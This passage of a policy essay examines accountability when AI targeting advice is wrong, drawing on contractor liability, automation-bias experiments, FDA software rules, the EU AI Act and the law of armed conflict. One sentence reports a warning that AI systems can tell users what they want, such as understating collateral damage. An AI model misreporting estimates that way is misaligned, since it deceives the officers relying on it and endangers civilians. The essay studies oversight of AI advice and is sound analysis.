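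*Hencely* makes it only slightly easier for the family of someone killed in a mistaken strike to sue a contractor. The majority assumed that contractors might still be immune when a suit challenges what is really the military's own decision, and a decision to strike seems as clear an example as any. Relatives of the people killed on Flight 655 sued the companies behind the ship's Aegis combat system as well as the government, and in 1992 a federal appeals court rejected both claims. After *Hencely*, a family might do better by arguing that software failed to do what its contract required. To prove it, they would need the contract, the test results and the logs, most of which are probably secret. The three dissenting justices wanted to keep such cases out of court altogether, partly because lawyers could demand sensitive military documents and question commanders about wartime decisions.

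Congress could also change the rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) lists options from restoring broad immunity to removing contractors' protection under the combatant-activities exception. Meanwhile, the decision may influence how companies behave even if no strike victim ever wins. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) expected them to reconsider the risks they accept and the prices they charge.

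### People who never chose the system

People watched by a targeting system cannot influence it by switching to a competitor, as chatbot users can. They did not choose the system, usually cannot sue over it, and may never learn that it existed. The customer is the armed force, which may not know when the system has made a mistake either.

US rules require the military to investigate credible reports of serious violations. Just Security argues that it must also publish what it finds. Hudson (2026) points out in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* that, in practice, no rule forces the Pentagon to suspend a system, commission an independent audit or explain itself publicly after grave harm to civilians. Families can wait through months of secrecy to learn whether a database, a contractor or a commander was at fault.

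Secrecy also weakens deterrence. If only one mistaken strike in ten is discovered, an officer who cares only about her career would need to expect a penalty ten times as heavy to be as careful as she would be if every mistake were discovered. Most officers care about more than their careers, but an institution that relies only on their conscience cannot tell when it has failed.

### Whether accountability makes people check

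Psychologists began to study this question in aircraft cockpits. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes a simulation in which 80 students monitored gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that was right 94% of the time. The aid did not flag six events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.4 of them, while those without it missed 0.2. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed nearly four of them, although they could have caught the errors by checking gauges they knew were always accurate.

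In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer such errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. In a newer study closer to military work, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more mistakes, but the difference disappeared among those who were accountable for their performance.

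The results for professionals are less encouraging. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making airline pilots accountable for their performance in a simulator had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did make fewer errors, whether or not the researchers had told them they were accountable. Feeling responsible might make people check, or careful pilots might be more likely to feel responsible. The researchers' instructions may also have made little difference because the pilots' job already holds them accountable.

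Tests with AI suggest that reminding people of their responsibility does little. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, tried several ways to stop people from thoughtlessly accepting an AI's ratings of job applicants. According to BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*, emphasising to people that the final decision was theirs did not help, but giving them more detailed ratings did. Money has a stronger effect than reminders. Marcoccia and colleagues found that people paid for accuracy consulted the AI less and answered more accurately, though they still admitted ignorance far less often than people without AI.

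Having a stake in the work may also matter. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks (2025)* compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. All four gave experts tasks that resembled their own jobs, whereas most of the nine used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly. The two groups of studies differed in both expertise and motivation, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

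The evidence favours telling people exactly what they will have to justify. An officer can act on an instruction such as "You will have to show which new image you compared with the record." Saying only "You are responsible for this target" is the kind of reminder that failed in recruitment. Superiors' choice of measures also matters, because a unit that ranks its analysts by targets processed per shift is holding them accountable for speed.

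### Blaming the machine and blaming the operator

Accountability can also make people more likely to follow AI advice. Michael Hay, an Army research psychologist, warns in an article for the Modern War Institute that commanders who trust their own judgment and turn out to be wrong may look reckless, while those who followed an AI can argue that they used the best tool available. Suppose an officer thinks there is a 70% chance that an AI's recommendation to strike is wrong, and that the harm to her career would be 2 if she followed a wrong recommendation and 10 if she overruled a right one. The average harm to her career is then 1.4 if she follows the recommendation and 3 if she overrules it, so an officer who cared only about her career would approve a strike that she believes is probably a mistake.

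Hay offers this as a risk, but there is some evidence against it. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies in which 1,801 people read about a harmful mistake by a two-member team at a bank. Participants assigned the human 7 to 14 points more responsibility on a 100-point scale when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person, apparently because they saw the AI as less free to act on its own. The pattern held even when they imagined being the human on the team. But participants risked nothing by accepting blame for an imaginary loan decision, and an officer facing a court-martial might be less willing to accept it.

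The number of options software leaves people seems to affect how responsible they feel. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone that got into trouble ten times. Each time, participants had up to seven seconds to pick one of six actions, but for some of them an AI system had disabled all but four, two or one of the actions. On the last flight, every action led to a crash. People with only one action available felt less responsible than everyone else, whereas people with two felt about as responsible as those with six. Everyone could also refuse to act, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions.

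A targeting screen with one recommended strike and an approve button resembles the single-action version. Real alternatives, such as waiting for a newer image, might help an officer feel that the decision is hers, but would not necessarily improve it. The single-action group chose more accurately than the others because the AI left the right action available on every flight before the last. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings raised the concern that military software could erode accountability if its interface weakens users' sense of moral agency.

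Blame can also fall on someone who had little control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, except that the person protects the technology's reputation. One of her examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought the reactor had too much water, when it had too little. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level in a crucial tank, and the indirect reading they relied on was misleading. Managers had also ignored recurring trouble with the filters that set off the accident. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times attributed the accident primarily to human error in a front-page headline.

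Elish does not deny that the operators made mistakes, but she objects to stopping there. The analyst who clicks "confirm" on a wrong label could easily be blamed in the same way, since her name is on the record. If she had 500 labels to confirm that day and the screen hid the age of the evidence, punishing her would leave the next analyst with the same screen and workload. Both kinds of misplaced blame can follow one strike, with a senior officer blaming the software and an investigator blaming the analyst.

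### Is there a responsibility gap?

The idea of a responsibility gap comes from debates about autonomous weapons. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* adapts a scenario from the philosopher Robert Sparrow in which a general sends an AI-driven aircraft to attack a factory, but the aircraft bombs a column of surrendering soldiers instead. The general did not order this and the aircraft is not a moral agent, so it seems nobody can fairly be blamed. Responsibility seems easier to assign in decision support, because a person always approves the strike.

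Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that armed forces will assign responsibility for accidents with autonomous systems as they already do when ships run aground or planes crash. People can be responsible without direct control. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 fighter from an aircraft carrier, the pilot keeps her hands off the stick because the computer handles the launch more safely, but she remains responsible for the aircraft. Armed forces can also discipline people without proving a war crime. A navy can remove a captain from command after a grounding because it has lost confidence in him.

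Those who see a responsibility gap reply that approval is the last of many decisions. One person maintains a database, another sets a confidence threshold, engineers choose what the screen displays, and a senior officer decides how many targets each reviewer must check. Each may act reasonably given what the others seem to be doing. Just Security describes the failure of legal review at Minab as systemic rather than individual. The commander who approved that strike is easy to name, but if he had no reason to doubt the file, blaming him would satisfy the doctrine but would not show what went wrong.

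Kahn's side is right that somebody is always legally answerable for a strike. Matching the penalty to the fault is harder, because serious criminal liability requires a guilty mind, and a chain of small oversights may not involve one. A ship captain is a better model here than a war criminal. A navy can hold a captain to account for how he ran his ship, including his failure to post lookouts, without claiming that he wanted it to hit the rocks. Armed forces could treat the commander of a targeting cell the same way if their rules stated what a well-run cell must do and they had evidence of what the cell had done.

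### Records that separate negligence from reasonable error

To determine who is responsible when AI advice is wrong, an investigator has to reconstruct what an officer could have known and what she did about it. A log that shows only that she approved a target at 10:14 is nearly useless for this.

| Record | What it helps an investigator decide |
|---|---|
| The screen as the officer saw it, and the software version | Whether the mistake was visible to her |
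| Dates of the newest evidence and the last review | Whether she had reason to doubt the file |
| Each alert, who dismissed it and why | Whether she ignored a warning or never received one |
| Other sources that she opened | Whether she checked the advice against independent evidence |
| Any judgment she recorded before seeing the advice | Whether the software changed her mind |
| Time spent, the deadline and her workload that shift | Whether she chose to rush or had no alternative |
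| What her unit had told her about the system's accuracy | Whether her trust in it was reasonable |

Suppose two officers each approve a strike on what turns out to be a clinic. The first compared an image from that morning with the file and found no difference, because the clinic had moved into a former barracks without changing the outside. The second dismissed an alert that the file was nine years old and approved the strike in 15 seconds, despite having hours to decide and few other targets to review. Only the second officer was negligent, even though the outcomes were the same.

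Time spent on a file is the easiest of these records to collect and the easiest to misread, because an officer can leave a file open without reading it, and some checks need only seconds. *When No One Owns the Judgment (2026)*, which discusses academic peer review, makes the related point that a record of AI use does not establish whether a reviewer understood the review and could defend it. It proposes concentrating on the points where somebody must own a judgment. In targeting, an officer at such a point might write one sentence explaining why she believes a building is still in military use.

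The form should require a reason for approvals as well as refusals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026 (2026)* describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. A platform that requires one click to approve but a paragraph to refuse would nudge tired staff towards approving.

Investigators should also examine a random sample of approvals, including those that turned out well. If a hundred officers skip the same check and one of them approves a strike that hits a school, an inquiry into that strike will find one negligent officer and miss the other 99. The logs would have to be kept where neither the unit nor the software company can alter them, since either might have reason to. They can remain classified, as long as the investigators are cleared to read them.

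## Rules on relying on AI in medicine and under EU law

It is easier to judge fairly whether an officer checked AI advice enough if a rule told her beforehand which checks to make. Civilian regulators have written rules of this kind. American law regulates medical software more strictly when a doctor cannot examine the reasons for its advice or has no time to do so. EU law adds duties for AI systems whose mistakes could seriously harm people, but exempts military uses.

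### The American test for medical software

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software, and manufacturers of many devices need its clearance or approval before they can sell them. In 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act exempted some software that advises health professionals. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), its current guidance, explains the four conditions that such software must meet:

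1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as X-rays or heart traces.
2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms, test results and treatment guidelines.
3. It gives a professional recommendations to consider, without replacing or directing her judgment.
4. It enables her to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

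Doctors can still use software that fails these conditions, but FDA's device rules then apply to it. The law therefore accepts either of two protections against bad advice, the doctor's own ability to find the mistake or a regulator's oversight of the product. In the threshold model, a doctor who cannot check individual recommendations depends entirely on how often the software is right, so someone has to establish that rate in advance.

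Two of FDA's examples show how the fourth condition works. Both programs support non-urgent decisions by searching a database of clinical studies for those relevant to a patient, then ranking the approved treatments. The first program, which ranks chemotherapy drugs, explains how its makers selected the studies, identifies the full reports, summarises each study's strength and shows which studies best match the patient. A doctor could notice that the top-ranked drug had succeeded only in much younger patients and choose the second. FDA does not count this program as a device.

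The second program ranks treatments for depression. It shows the doctor which facts about the patient it used, but does not give her the full studies or identify the closest matches. She could not find the same weakness, so the program is a device, even if its rankings are as accurate as the first program's.

The first condition is stricter. Software that highlights abnormalities in a scan is a device however well it explains its output, whereas software that works from a radiologist's written report can be exempt. If the same test applied to targeting, the model that draws yellow boxes on drone images would need outside oversight, but software that ranked targets from analysts' reports might not. FDA also lets exempt software use results from other medical devices, provided that people used those devices as labelled. The doctor therefore relies on results from products that FDA already regulates.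 A commander who receives a label from an analyst has no such assurance about the software used to produce it.

### Decisions that leave no time for review

The FDA holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth condition, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the reasons for its advice. The table gives five of the agency's examples.

| Software | What decides its status | How FDA treats it |
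|---|---|---|
| Ranks chemotherapy drugs and identifies the studies | The doctor can review the basis | Not a device |
| Ranks depression treatments without the full studies | She cannot review the basis | Device |
| Recommends one course of care for chronic back pain | She has time to review it | FDA does not intend to enforce device rules |
| Recommends care for acute back pain after an injury | She may have to act immediately | Device |
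| Highlights abnormalities in a scan | It analyses an image | Device |

For FDA, urgency depends on the decision being made rather than the ward where it is made. In FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a public briefing in March, an official says that software does not become a device merely because doctors use it in acute care. A program that predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours fails the fourth condition, but some other programs that warn of harm within 24 hours may pass. The test is whether the professional has enough time to consider the basis of the advice, and FDA does not specify how many minutes are enough. By the same reasoning, a strike on a fixed building that staff have studied for months is not time-critical just because it happens in a war.

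In January 2026, FDA revised the guidance to count urgency against software only under the fourth condition, rather than under both the third and the fourth. A corrected version on January 29 removed leftover references to time-critical decisions from the discussion of the third condition. FDA also said it would not enforce device rules against software that fails the third condition by giving a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate. This does not help urgent software, which still fails the fourth condition. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) links the revision to the administration's emphasis on deregulation, but the agency kept the rule on urgency.

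The guidance states that automation bias increases in urgent situations, but it cites only a 2004 aeronautics paper by Cummings for this. The time-limit experiments described earlier only partly support the claim, since hurried people did not consistently accept more wrong advice. A stronger justification for the rule is that doctors cannot review reasons if they do not have time to read them.

### How the stakes enter

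The Cures Act test depends less on the stakes than on whether a clinician can check the software's recommendation and has time to do so. The program that ranks chemotherapy drugs is exempt, even though the choice of drug can be a matter of life and death. The government can end an exemption if it finds, after public comment, that the software is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

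A discussion paper on generative AI that the FDA published in August 2026 gives more weight to the stakes. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA paper assesses risk by what the software does, from providing information to acting on its own, and by the consequences of relying on a wrong output. A program that summarises a patient's history before a routine appointment would probably score low on both, while one that adjusted the dose of a powerful drug by itself would score high.

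Who uses the software also matters. Under the existing test, software that advises patients directly is always a device. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that generative AI for patients may also need stricter controls than AI for clinicians, because people with less expertise are worse at recognising errors. A military version would distinguish an imagery analyst from a staff officer who asks a chatbot about the same image.

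None of this is policy yet. Covington notes that the discussion paper does not specify how much evidence each level of risk would require. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the FDA plans to draft guidance on generative AI over the coming year.

### Whether clinicians catch wrong advice

The exemption protects patients only if doctors who can review the advice do so and notice when it is wrong. The fourth condition concerns how the software is designed and what it is for, so a program can meet it even if most of its users never open the studies. The FDA says some developers may need to test how people use their software, but it has no specific recommendations on what such a test should show.

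In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues found that wrong AI advice significantly reduced radiologists' accuracy in reading mammograms, whatever their experience. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow the AI, but it also cites a study in which experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss problems that automation had not flagged.

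Reading mammograms is ordinary work for many radiologists, yet wrong advice still misled them. The mammography result therefore weakens the idea, raised by the survey in the previous section, that experts resist automation bias when a task resembles their own job.

In the 2026 experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, wrong advice also led pathologists to change some of their correct judgments, even though they had first judged every image alone, which doctors rarely do in practice. A regulator cannot learn from either experiment how often doctors miss a particular product's mistakes in a particular clinic.

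Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two kinds of automation bias that call for different remedies. In the weak kind, a person follows advice without looking at available evidence against it. In the strong kind, she looks at that evidence but follows the advice anyway because she gives the system more authority. The FDA's fourth condition helps mainly with the weak kind, by making evidence easier to find. It does less for the strong kind, because a doctor who trusts the software over the studies will not benefit much from links to them.

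They also argue that an error may fall outside automation bias if the person had no reasonable chance to check. Applying this to the reports of rushed reviews of Lavender's recommendations, they say that if the analysts really had too little time, the resulting deaths would be examples of wrongful use of the system, not of the analysts' bias. Whether or not one accepts the definition, it shifts attention to whoever set the workload, as FDA's rule on urgency shifts it to the product and its intended use.

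### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act covers many fields and sets its main duties for "high-risk" systems, so whether the strictest duties apply depends first on the stakes. High-risk systems include AI used in policing, migration, employment and critical infrastructure, as well as AI safety components in products such as medical devices.

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse any output. Providers must also supply the system in a way that enables overseers to stay aware of automation bias, particularly when it gives recommendations for people to act on.

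Awareness alone is a weak remedy, as shown by Jones and colleagues' experiments, in which students ignored a warning. The power to override is also limited, because a person will use it only when she suspects a mistake. Both duties are necessary, since an officer cannot oversee a system if she cannot reject its recommendations, but neither helps her decide which ones to reject.

Regulators may also struggle to tell whether a company has complied. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance testing cannot easily handle a requirement for effective human oversight. An inspector can press an override button to confirm that it works. But finding out whether staff press it at the right times would require a test with deliberate mistakes among the AI's outputs, like the one suggested earlier for military exercises.

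Article 14 is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out wanted people from camera footage. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Suppose a system scans 100,000 faces, including those of ten wanted people, and flags nine of the ten along with 100 innocent people. A reviewer who catches 80% of false matches and wrongly rejects 5% of true ones would leave about nine true matches and 20 false ones. If a second, equally good reviewer also had to confirm them, about eight true matches and four false ones would remain. The second reviewer would help much less if both had only the same blurred photograph.

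EU or national law can waive the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. A false match in those settings can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border, so the safeguard may be missing where a mistake would be especially serious. Civilian law does not always become stricter as the stakes rise, because lawmakers also consider the burden on the authorities.

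### The military exclusion and the delay

Article 2(3), reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* page, excludes AI systems from the Act insofar as people sell or use them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies whether the user is a public body or a private contractor. An army's targeting software is therefore outside Article 14. If a company sells face-recognition software to both an army and an airport, the Act still covers the airport's use.

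The boundary is less clear when police and intelligence agencies do similar work. A post on the legal website Verfassungsblog warns that national security and public security are hard to separate, which could create legal uncertainty. If two agencies search the same crowd for the same suspect, the rules on checking a match could depend on how each describes its purpose.

The Act's exclusion of military AI is weak evidence that Article 14 would be unsuitable for war. Recital 24 justifies the exclusion by the member states' responsibility for national security and by the special features of defence policy, which is subject to public international law. These reasons concern who should make the rules, and they leave open whether a commander, like a civilian official, should have to be aware of automation bias and be free to reject a recommendation.

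Article 14 is also untested in practice, because it does not apply until 2027 at the earliest. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in policing and employment, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The original deadline for stand-alone systems was August 2, 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay partly to late technical standards meant to help companies comply.

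The same amendment weakened organisations' duty to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. Organisations now only have to take measures to support that understanding, which leaves more room for people to use a system without knowing its limits.

### Aircraft and crew

Medical regulation mostly separates the product from its user. The FDA oversees the software, and state bodies license the doctor. Aviation rules connect the two more closely. American and European rules require airliner cockpit designers to make equipment that a trained crew can use safely, and pilots need a separate qualification for each type of airliner they fly.

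In a 1992 experiment, Mosier and colleagues simulated an engine fire in which an automated checklist wrongly told pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning. Jovchevski and colleagues report that 75% of the pilots with the automated checklist complied, even though cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. Among those with a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake. Testing only the pilots' knowledge or only the checklist's accuracy would have missed this difference, because it arose from the way the pilots used the checklist.

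### What carries over to war

The central idea of the American test is not specific to medicine. A person who can examine the basis for advice, and has time to, can provide much of the protection against bad advice, but otherwise more of it has to come from testing and oversight beforehand. FDA's advice on what to show the user would also make sense for a targeting screen. The agency recommends identifying sources, for instance by giving the date or version of a guideline, and pointing out missing, corrupted or unexpected data. At Minab, the people approving the strike most needed to know how old the evidence was.

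The testing used for medical AI is harder to transfer to military use. Enemies change their appearance to defeat a particular program, as the Marines who hid from a detector under a cardboard box showed. Tumours do not do this, and patients usually want their doctors to reach the right diagnosis. A test may therefore be out of date within weeks at the front, even if it would remain informative for years in a hospital.

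Medicine also produces better evidence about outcomes than military operations do. A biopsy can show whether a suspicious shadow was cancer, and a patient whose treatment fails often comes back. The FDA has asked whether it could accept more uncertainty about a generative AI product before sale if the manufacturer monitored it closely afterwards. Armed forces often lack this option because they cannot find out whom they killed.

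Finally, medical evidence is much more open than military evidence. Researchers can publish a study of radiologists' mistakes, others can repeat it, and companies and patients can comment on the FDA's proposals. Military secrecy excludes outsiders who might notice what an officer and a cleared inspector both missed. A patient can also ask for a second opinion, whereas people near a target do not usually know that anyone is making a decision that affects them.

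These differences matter most when an officer has no time to check the AI's output. In medicine, prior testing can make up for the missing review, but in war the enemy may have made the test results unreliable. A ship's crew facing an apparent missile may therefore have neither reliable test results nor time for review. Staff planning a strike on a fixed building usually have time to review the evidence, so the medical rule needs much less adjustment for them.

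## What the law of war and military policy require

The law of armed conflict sets out what people must do before they attack, whether their information comes from a spy, a satellite or software. It has no special rule for AI advice. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes this law, holds that it applies to every military use of AI, including decision support. Military policies add more specific instructions, but most of these concern weapons, training or software design. Few specify what an officer must check before acting on an AI recommendation.

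### Verification, doubt and proportionality

The most detailed rules are in *Additional Protocol I of 1977* (text from the ICRC), a treaty that mainly covers wars between states. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. Article 52 defines a military objective as an object that contributes effectively to military action and whose destruction would bring a definite advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Whether a building qualifies therefore depends on its current use, which may have changed since its record was last updated.

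Just Security argues that using the outdated Minab record was hard to reconcile with the duty to verify, and that the failure to verify was a violation separate from the strike on the school. The duty covers planners as well as the commander who approves the attack, but lawyers could disagree about how far down the chain it extends, since an analyst who only labels vehicles may not count as a planner.

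The duty also continues after approval. Attackers must take constant care to spare civilians, and must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Just Security argues that investigators of the Minab attack need to establish whether anyone reassessed the target after the first of the three missiles. An alert that appears on a platform ten minutes after the commander approves an attack therefore matters as much as one that appears before approval.

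Article 50 of the treaty also requires attackers who are unsure whether a person is a civilian to treat them as one. Article 52 has a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. Both rules apply only when somebody has doubts, and the officers who read that the building in Minab was part of a naval base had no obvious reason to doubt it. A confident label from an AI system could also keep people from doubting. In experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, a chatbot's answer stopped people from replying "I don't know".

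Even when the target is military, Articles 51 and 57 prohibit an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Staff may have to make this judgment more than once, as an example from Rosen and Anderson-Samways shows. After choosing a target and a weapon, an analyst learns that the target is about to move. She asks the software for options that use only aircraft already nearby. It proposes a bomb with a larger blast radius and gives a new estimate of civilian harm. The earlier judgment about proportionality no longer applies, even though the target is the same.

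An AI system's estimate of collateral damage may be unreliable. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that AI systems can produce the answers users want, for instance by understating the damage when an accurate figure would complicate the mission. Researchers have seen this behaviour in experiments but not in documented military cases.

A less familiar rule in Article 57 requires attackers to choose the target that endangers civilians least when several offer a similar advantage. Software can create such a choice by listing ten radar sites for an officer who would otherwise know of only one. If it ranks them by military importance alone, the ranking does not help her choose lawfully.

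### Which states the rules bind

More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including Britain, China and Russia. The United States, Israel and Iran have not, so it did not bind any of them as a treaty in the 2026 war. Much of it still binds them as customary law, the rules that states generally follow because they accept them as law. Just Security describes the definition of a military objective and the duty to verify as widely recognised custom.

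The American position differs on two points. First, as mentioned earlier, the United States accepts a reasonable and good-faith belief that the target was lawful. Just Security argues that a sincere but negligent belief does not make a strike lawful.

The second point concerns doubt about whether a person or object is civilian. Earlier editions of the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* denied that customary law includes a presumption of civilian status. A 2023 revision instructs commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. This is close to the protocol's rule, but the manual does not specify how strong the information must be. An AI label is information, so an officer could argue that the label alone was enough to overcome the presumption.

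States that joined the protocol have also limited what it requires of them. Algeria declared that what is feasible depends on "the circumstances and the information and means available at the time", according to the text in the legal database of WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. Britain made a similar statement and added that the presumptions apply only when substantial doubt remains after an assessment, and that they do not override a commander's duty to protect his own troops.

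The "means available" to an army can raise the legal standard as well as lower it. An army without satellites does not have to use satellite images, but a commander whose software can flag buildings that have changed use will find it harder to argue that he did everything feasible if he leaves it switched off. Maven's new ability to reassess old intelligence may therefore have increased what the law requires of American commanders.

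### The reasonable commander

Courts judge a commander's decision by what he could have known when he made it. After the Second World War, an American tribunal at Nuremberg tried the German general Lothar Rendulic, who had ordered his retreating troops to devastate northern Norway because he expected a Soviet advance, which never came. It acquitted him on that charge because the danger had seemed real to him, given the information he had.

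In the 2003 case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set out a test for whether an attack was disproportionate. It asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making "reasonable use of the information available", could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Under this test, a commander cannot defend himself by showing that he never looked at an image he could easily have opened.

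The reasonable-officer test is harder to apply when a whole headquarters relies on the same software. A court may judge what is reasonable partly by what other officers do. If most of them accept the platform's labels without checking further, an officer who does the same appears reasonable, even if the practice is poor. The law has no independent measure of how much trust a particular system deserves, so a court would need test results, training records and expert witnesses to decide whether the officers' habit was justified.

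### "Reasonable certainty" and "near certainty"

American forces also use two phrases that are not in the protocol. Rules of engagement for the 2003 invasion of Iraq required troops to positively identify a target before firing, and defined this as "reasonable certainty" that it was a legitimate military target. In 2013 President Obama set the higher standard of "near certainty" for counterterrorism strikes outside active war zones. President Trump could relax that standard for Somalia in 2017 because it was policy rather than law.

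Neither "near certainty" nor "reasonable certainty" has an official numerical definition. Readers might guess that "near certainty" means 95% or 99%, and few would apply it to a list on which one name in ten is wrong. "Reasonable certainty" leaves more room for disagreement. Even an official number would be hard to use. An officer could meet a 95% threshold with a meaningless estimate unless the armed force had evidence that its estimates were accurate.

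A fixed probability would also leave out part of what the law requires, because the duty to verify covers effort as well as confidence. Suppose two commanders each have a recommendation that is 95% likely to be right. The first is considering a warehouse in a town, which he could check by drone within the hour. The second is considering a launcher that seems about to fire and that no other sensor can observe. If both strike immediately, the second may have complied even if the launcher turns out to be a crane. The first has probably broken the duty to verify, even if the warehouse turns out to be full of weapons, because he had time to check.

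The threshold model allows a commander who is confident enough to skip an easy check. Article 57, read literally, does not. Feasibility replaces the model's burden of checking, but the article has no equivalent of the upper threshold above which a check is no longer worthwhile. Even after making every feasible check, a commander may not attack if he remains in doubt about whether the people he would hit are civilians.

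### A commander with only an AI recommendation

Suppose an AI system recommends striking a vehicle that it has identified as a launcher, with a confidence score of 94%, and the commander has no other information. The score usually comes from the model itself and may not match the share of such recommendations that are right. If launchers are rare among the vehicles the system scans, most of its confident identifications could be wrong, as in the earlier example of combatants among civilians. The commander needs to know how the system has performed on this kind of target in these conditions. If nobody has measured that, the score gives him little basis for reasonable certainty.

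Anyone who uses an AI system to decide on an attack must also consider what else they could find out. In its April 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, the ICRC warns that someone who attacks "based solely on" a system's output is acting as a "human rubber stamp". In its view, that person must use all the information reasonably available, including the output, to assess whether the attack is lawful. For a planned strike, this almost always rules out relying on the output alone, because older images, reports from people or public maps will be available for comparison.

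A ship's captain facing an apparent missile may have no information beyond an AI system's output. The ICRC's own wording would then seem to let him act on that output, since it is all that is reasonably available. The law therefore allows a commander to act on AI advice alone, but only if he had no feasible way of learning more and his information leaves no doubt of the kind that triggers the presumption of civilian status.

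The label also contains no information about the people nearby. To judge proportionality, he needs an estimate of civilian harm and some idea of what destroying the vehicle would achieve. If the software that produced the label also supplies both of these, he is relying on one source for all three.

These rules already prohibit much careless reliance on AI. But they do not specify how recent an image must be, how many sources an officer should consult, or what she should do with a system whose error rate she does not know. Armed forces have to settle these questions in their own policies.

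### American doctrine and Directive 3000.09

Joint Publication 3-60, the main US manual on targeting, is the American text that comes closest to a reliance standard, though it is not about AI. It requires target data to be current. On Just Security's reading, officers must review intelligence from all sources and may not simply accept a classification inherited from a database. The manual is authoritative, but as with other joint doctrine, commanders may depart from it in exceptional circumstances. If the press accounts of Minab are right, officers in that case did not follow this guidance, which suggests that someone needs to enforce a general instruction to keep data current.

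Most policies on AI are less specific about checking. The table compares an American text and a British one with NATO's principles and a declaration the United States launched in 2023.

| Text | Words closest to a rule on reliance | Whom it binds | How compliance is checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2012, revised 2023) | "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | The Pentagon, as internal policy | Testing, and review by senior officials for some autonomous weapons |
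| UK JSP 936 (2024), which applies principles from 2022 | Outputs "must be appropriately understood by relevant individuals" | The Ministry of Defence and the armed forces, as internal policy | A responsible senior officer in each part of defence, and higher approval for riskier projects |
| NATO principles (2021) | "appropriate levels of judgment and care" | Allies, as a political commitment | Mainly by each government, with standards from a NATO review board |
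| Political Declaration (2023) | Training to "mitigate the risk of automation bias" | Nobody in law | No outside inspection |

Directive 3000.09 requires the Pentagon to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of human judgment. The wording is deliberately flexible and does not require a person to approve each attack, because the right level of judgment depends on the weapon and the setting. For example, a gun that shoots down incoming rockets leaves less time for judgment than a bomber does.

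The directive does not cover decision-support systems. Rosen and Anderson-Samways attribute this gap to an assumption that such systems preserve human judgment because a person makes the final decision.

The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes some that find possible targets and point them out to an operator, so the directive can cover a targeting aid built into a weapon. It would not normally cover a separate platform such as Maven, even if that platform made the same recommendation. The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles apply to all its AI and require staff to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care", but that gives little guidance to an analyst deciding whether to open the original image.

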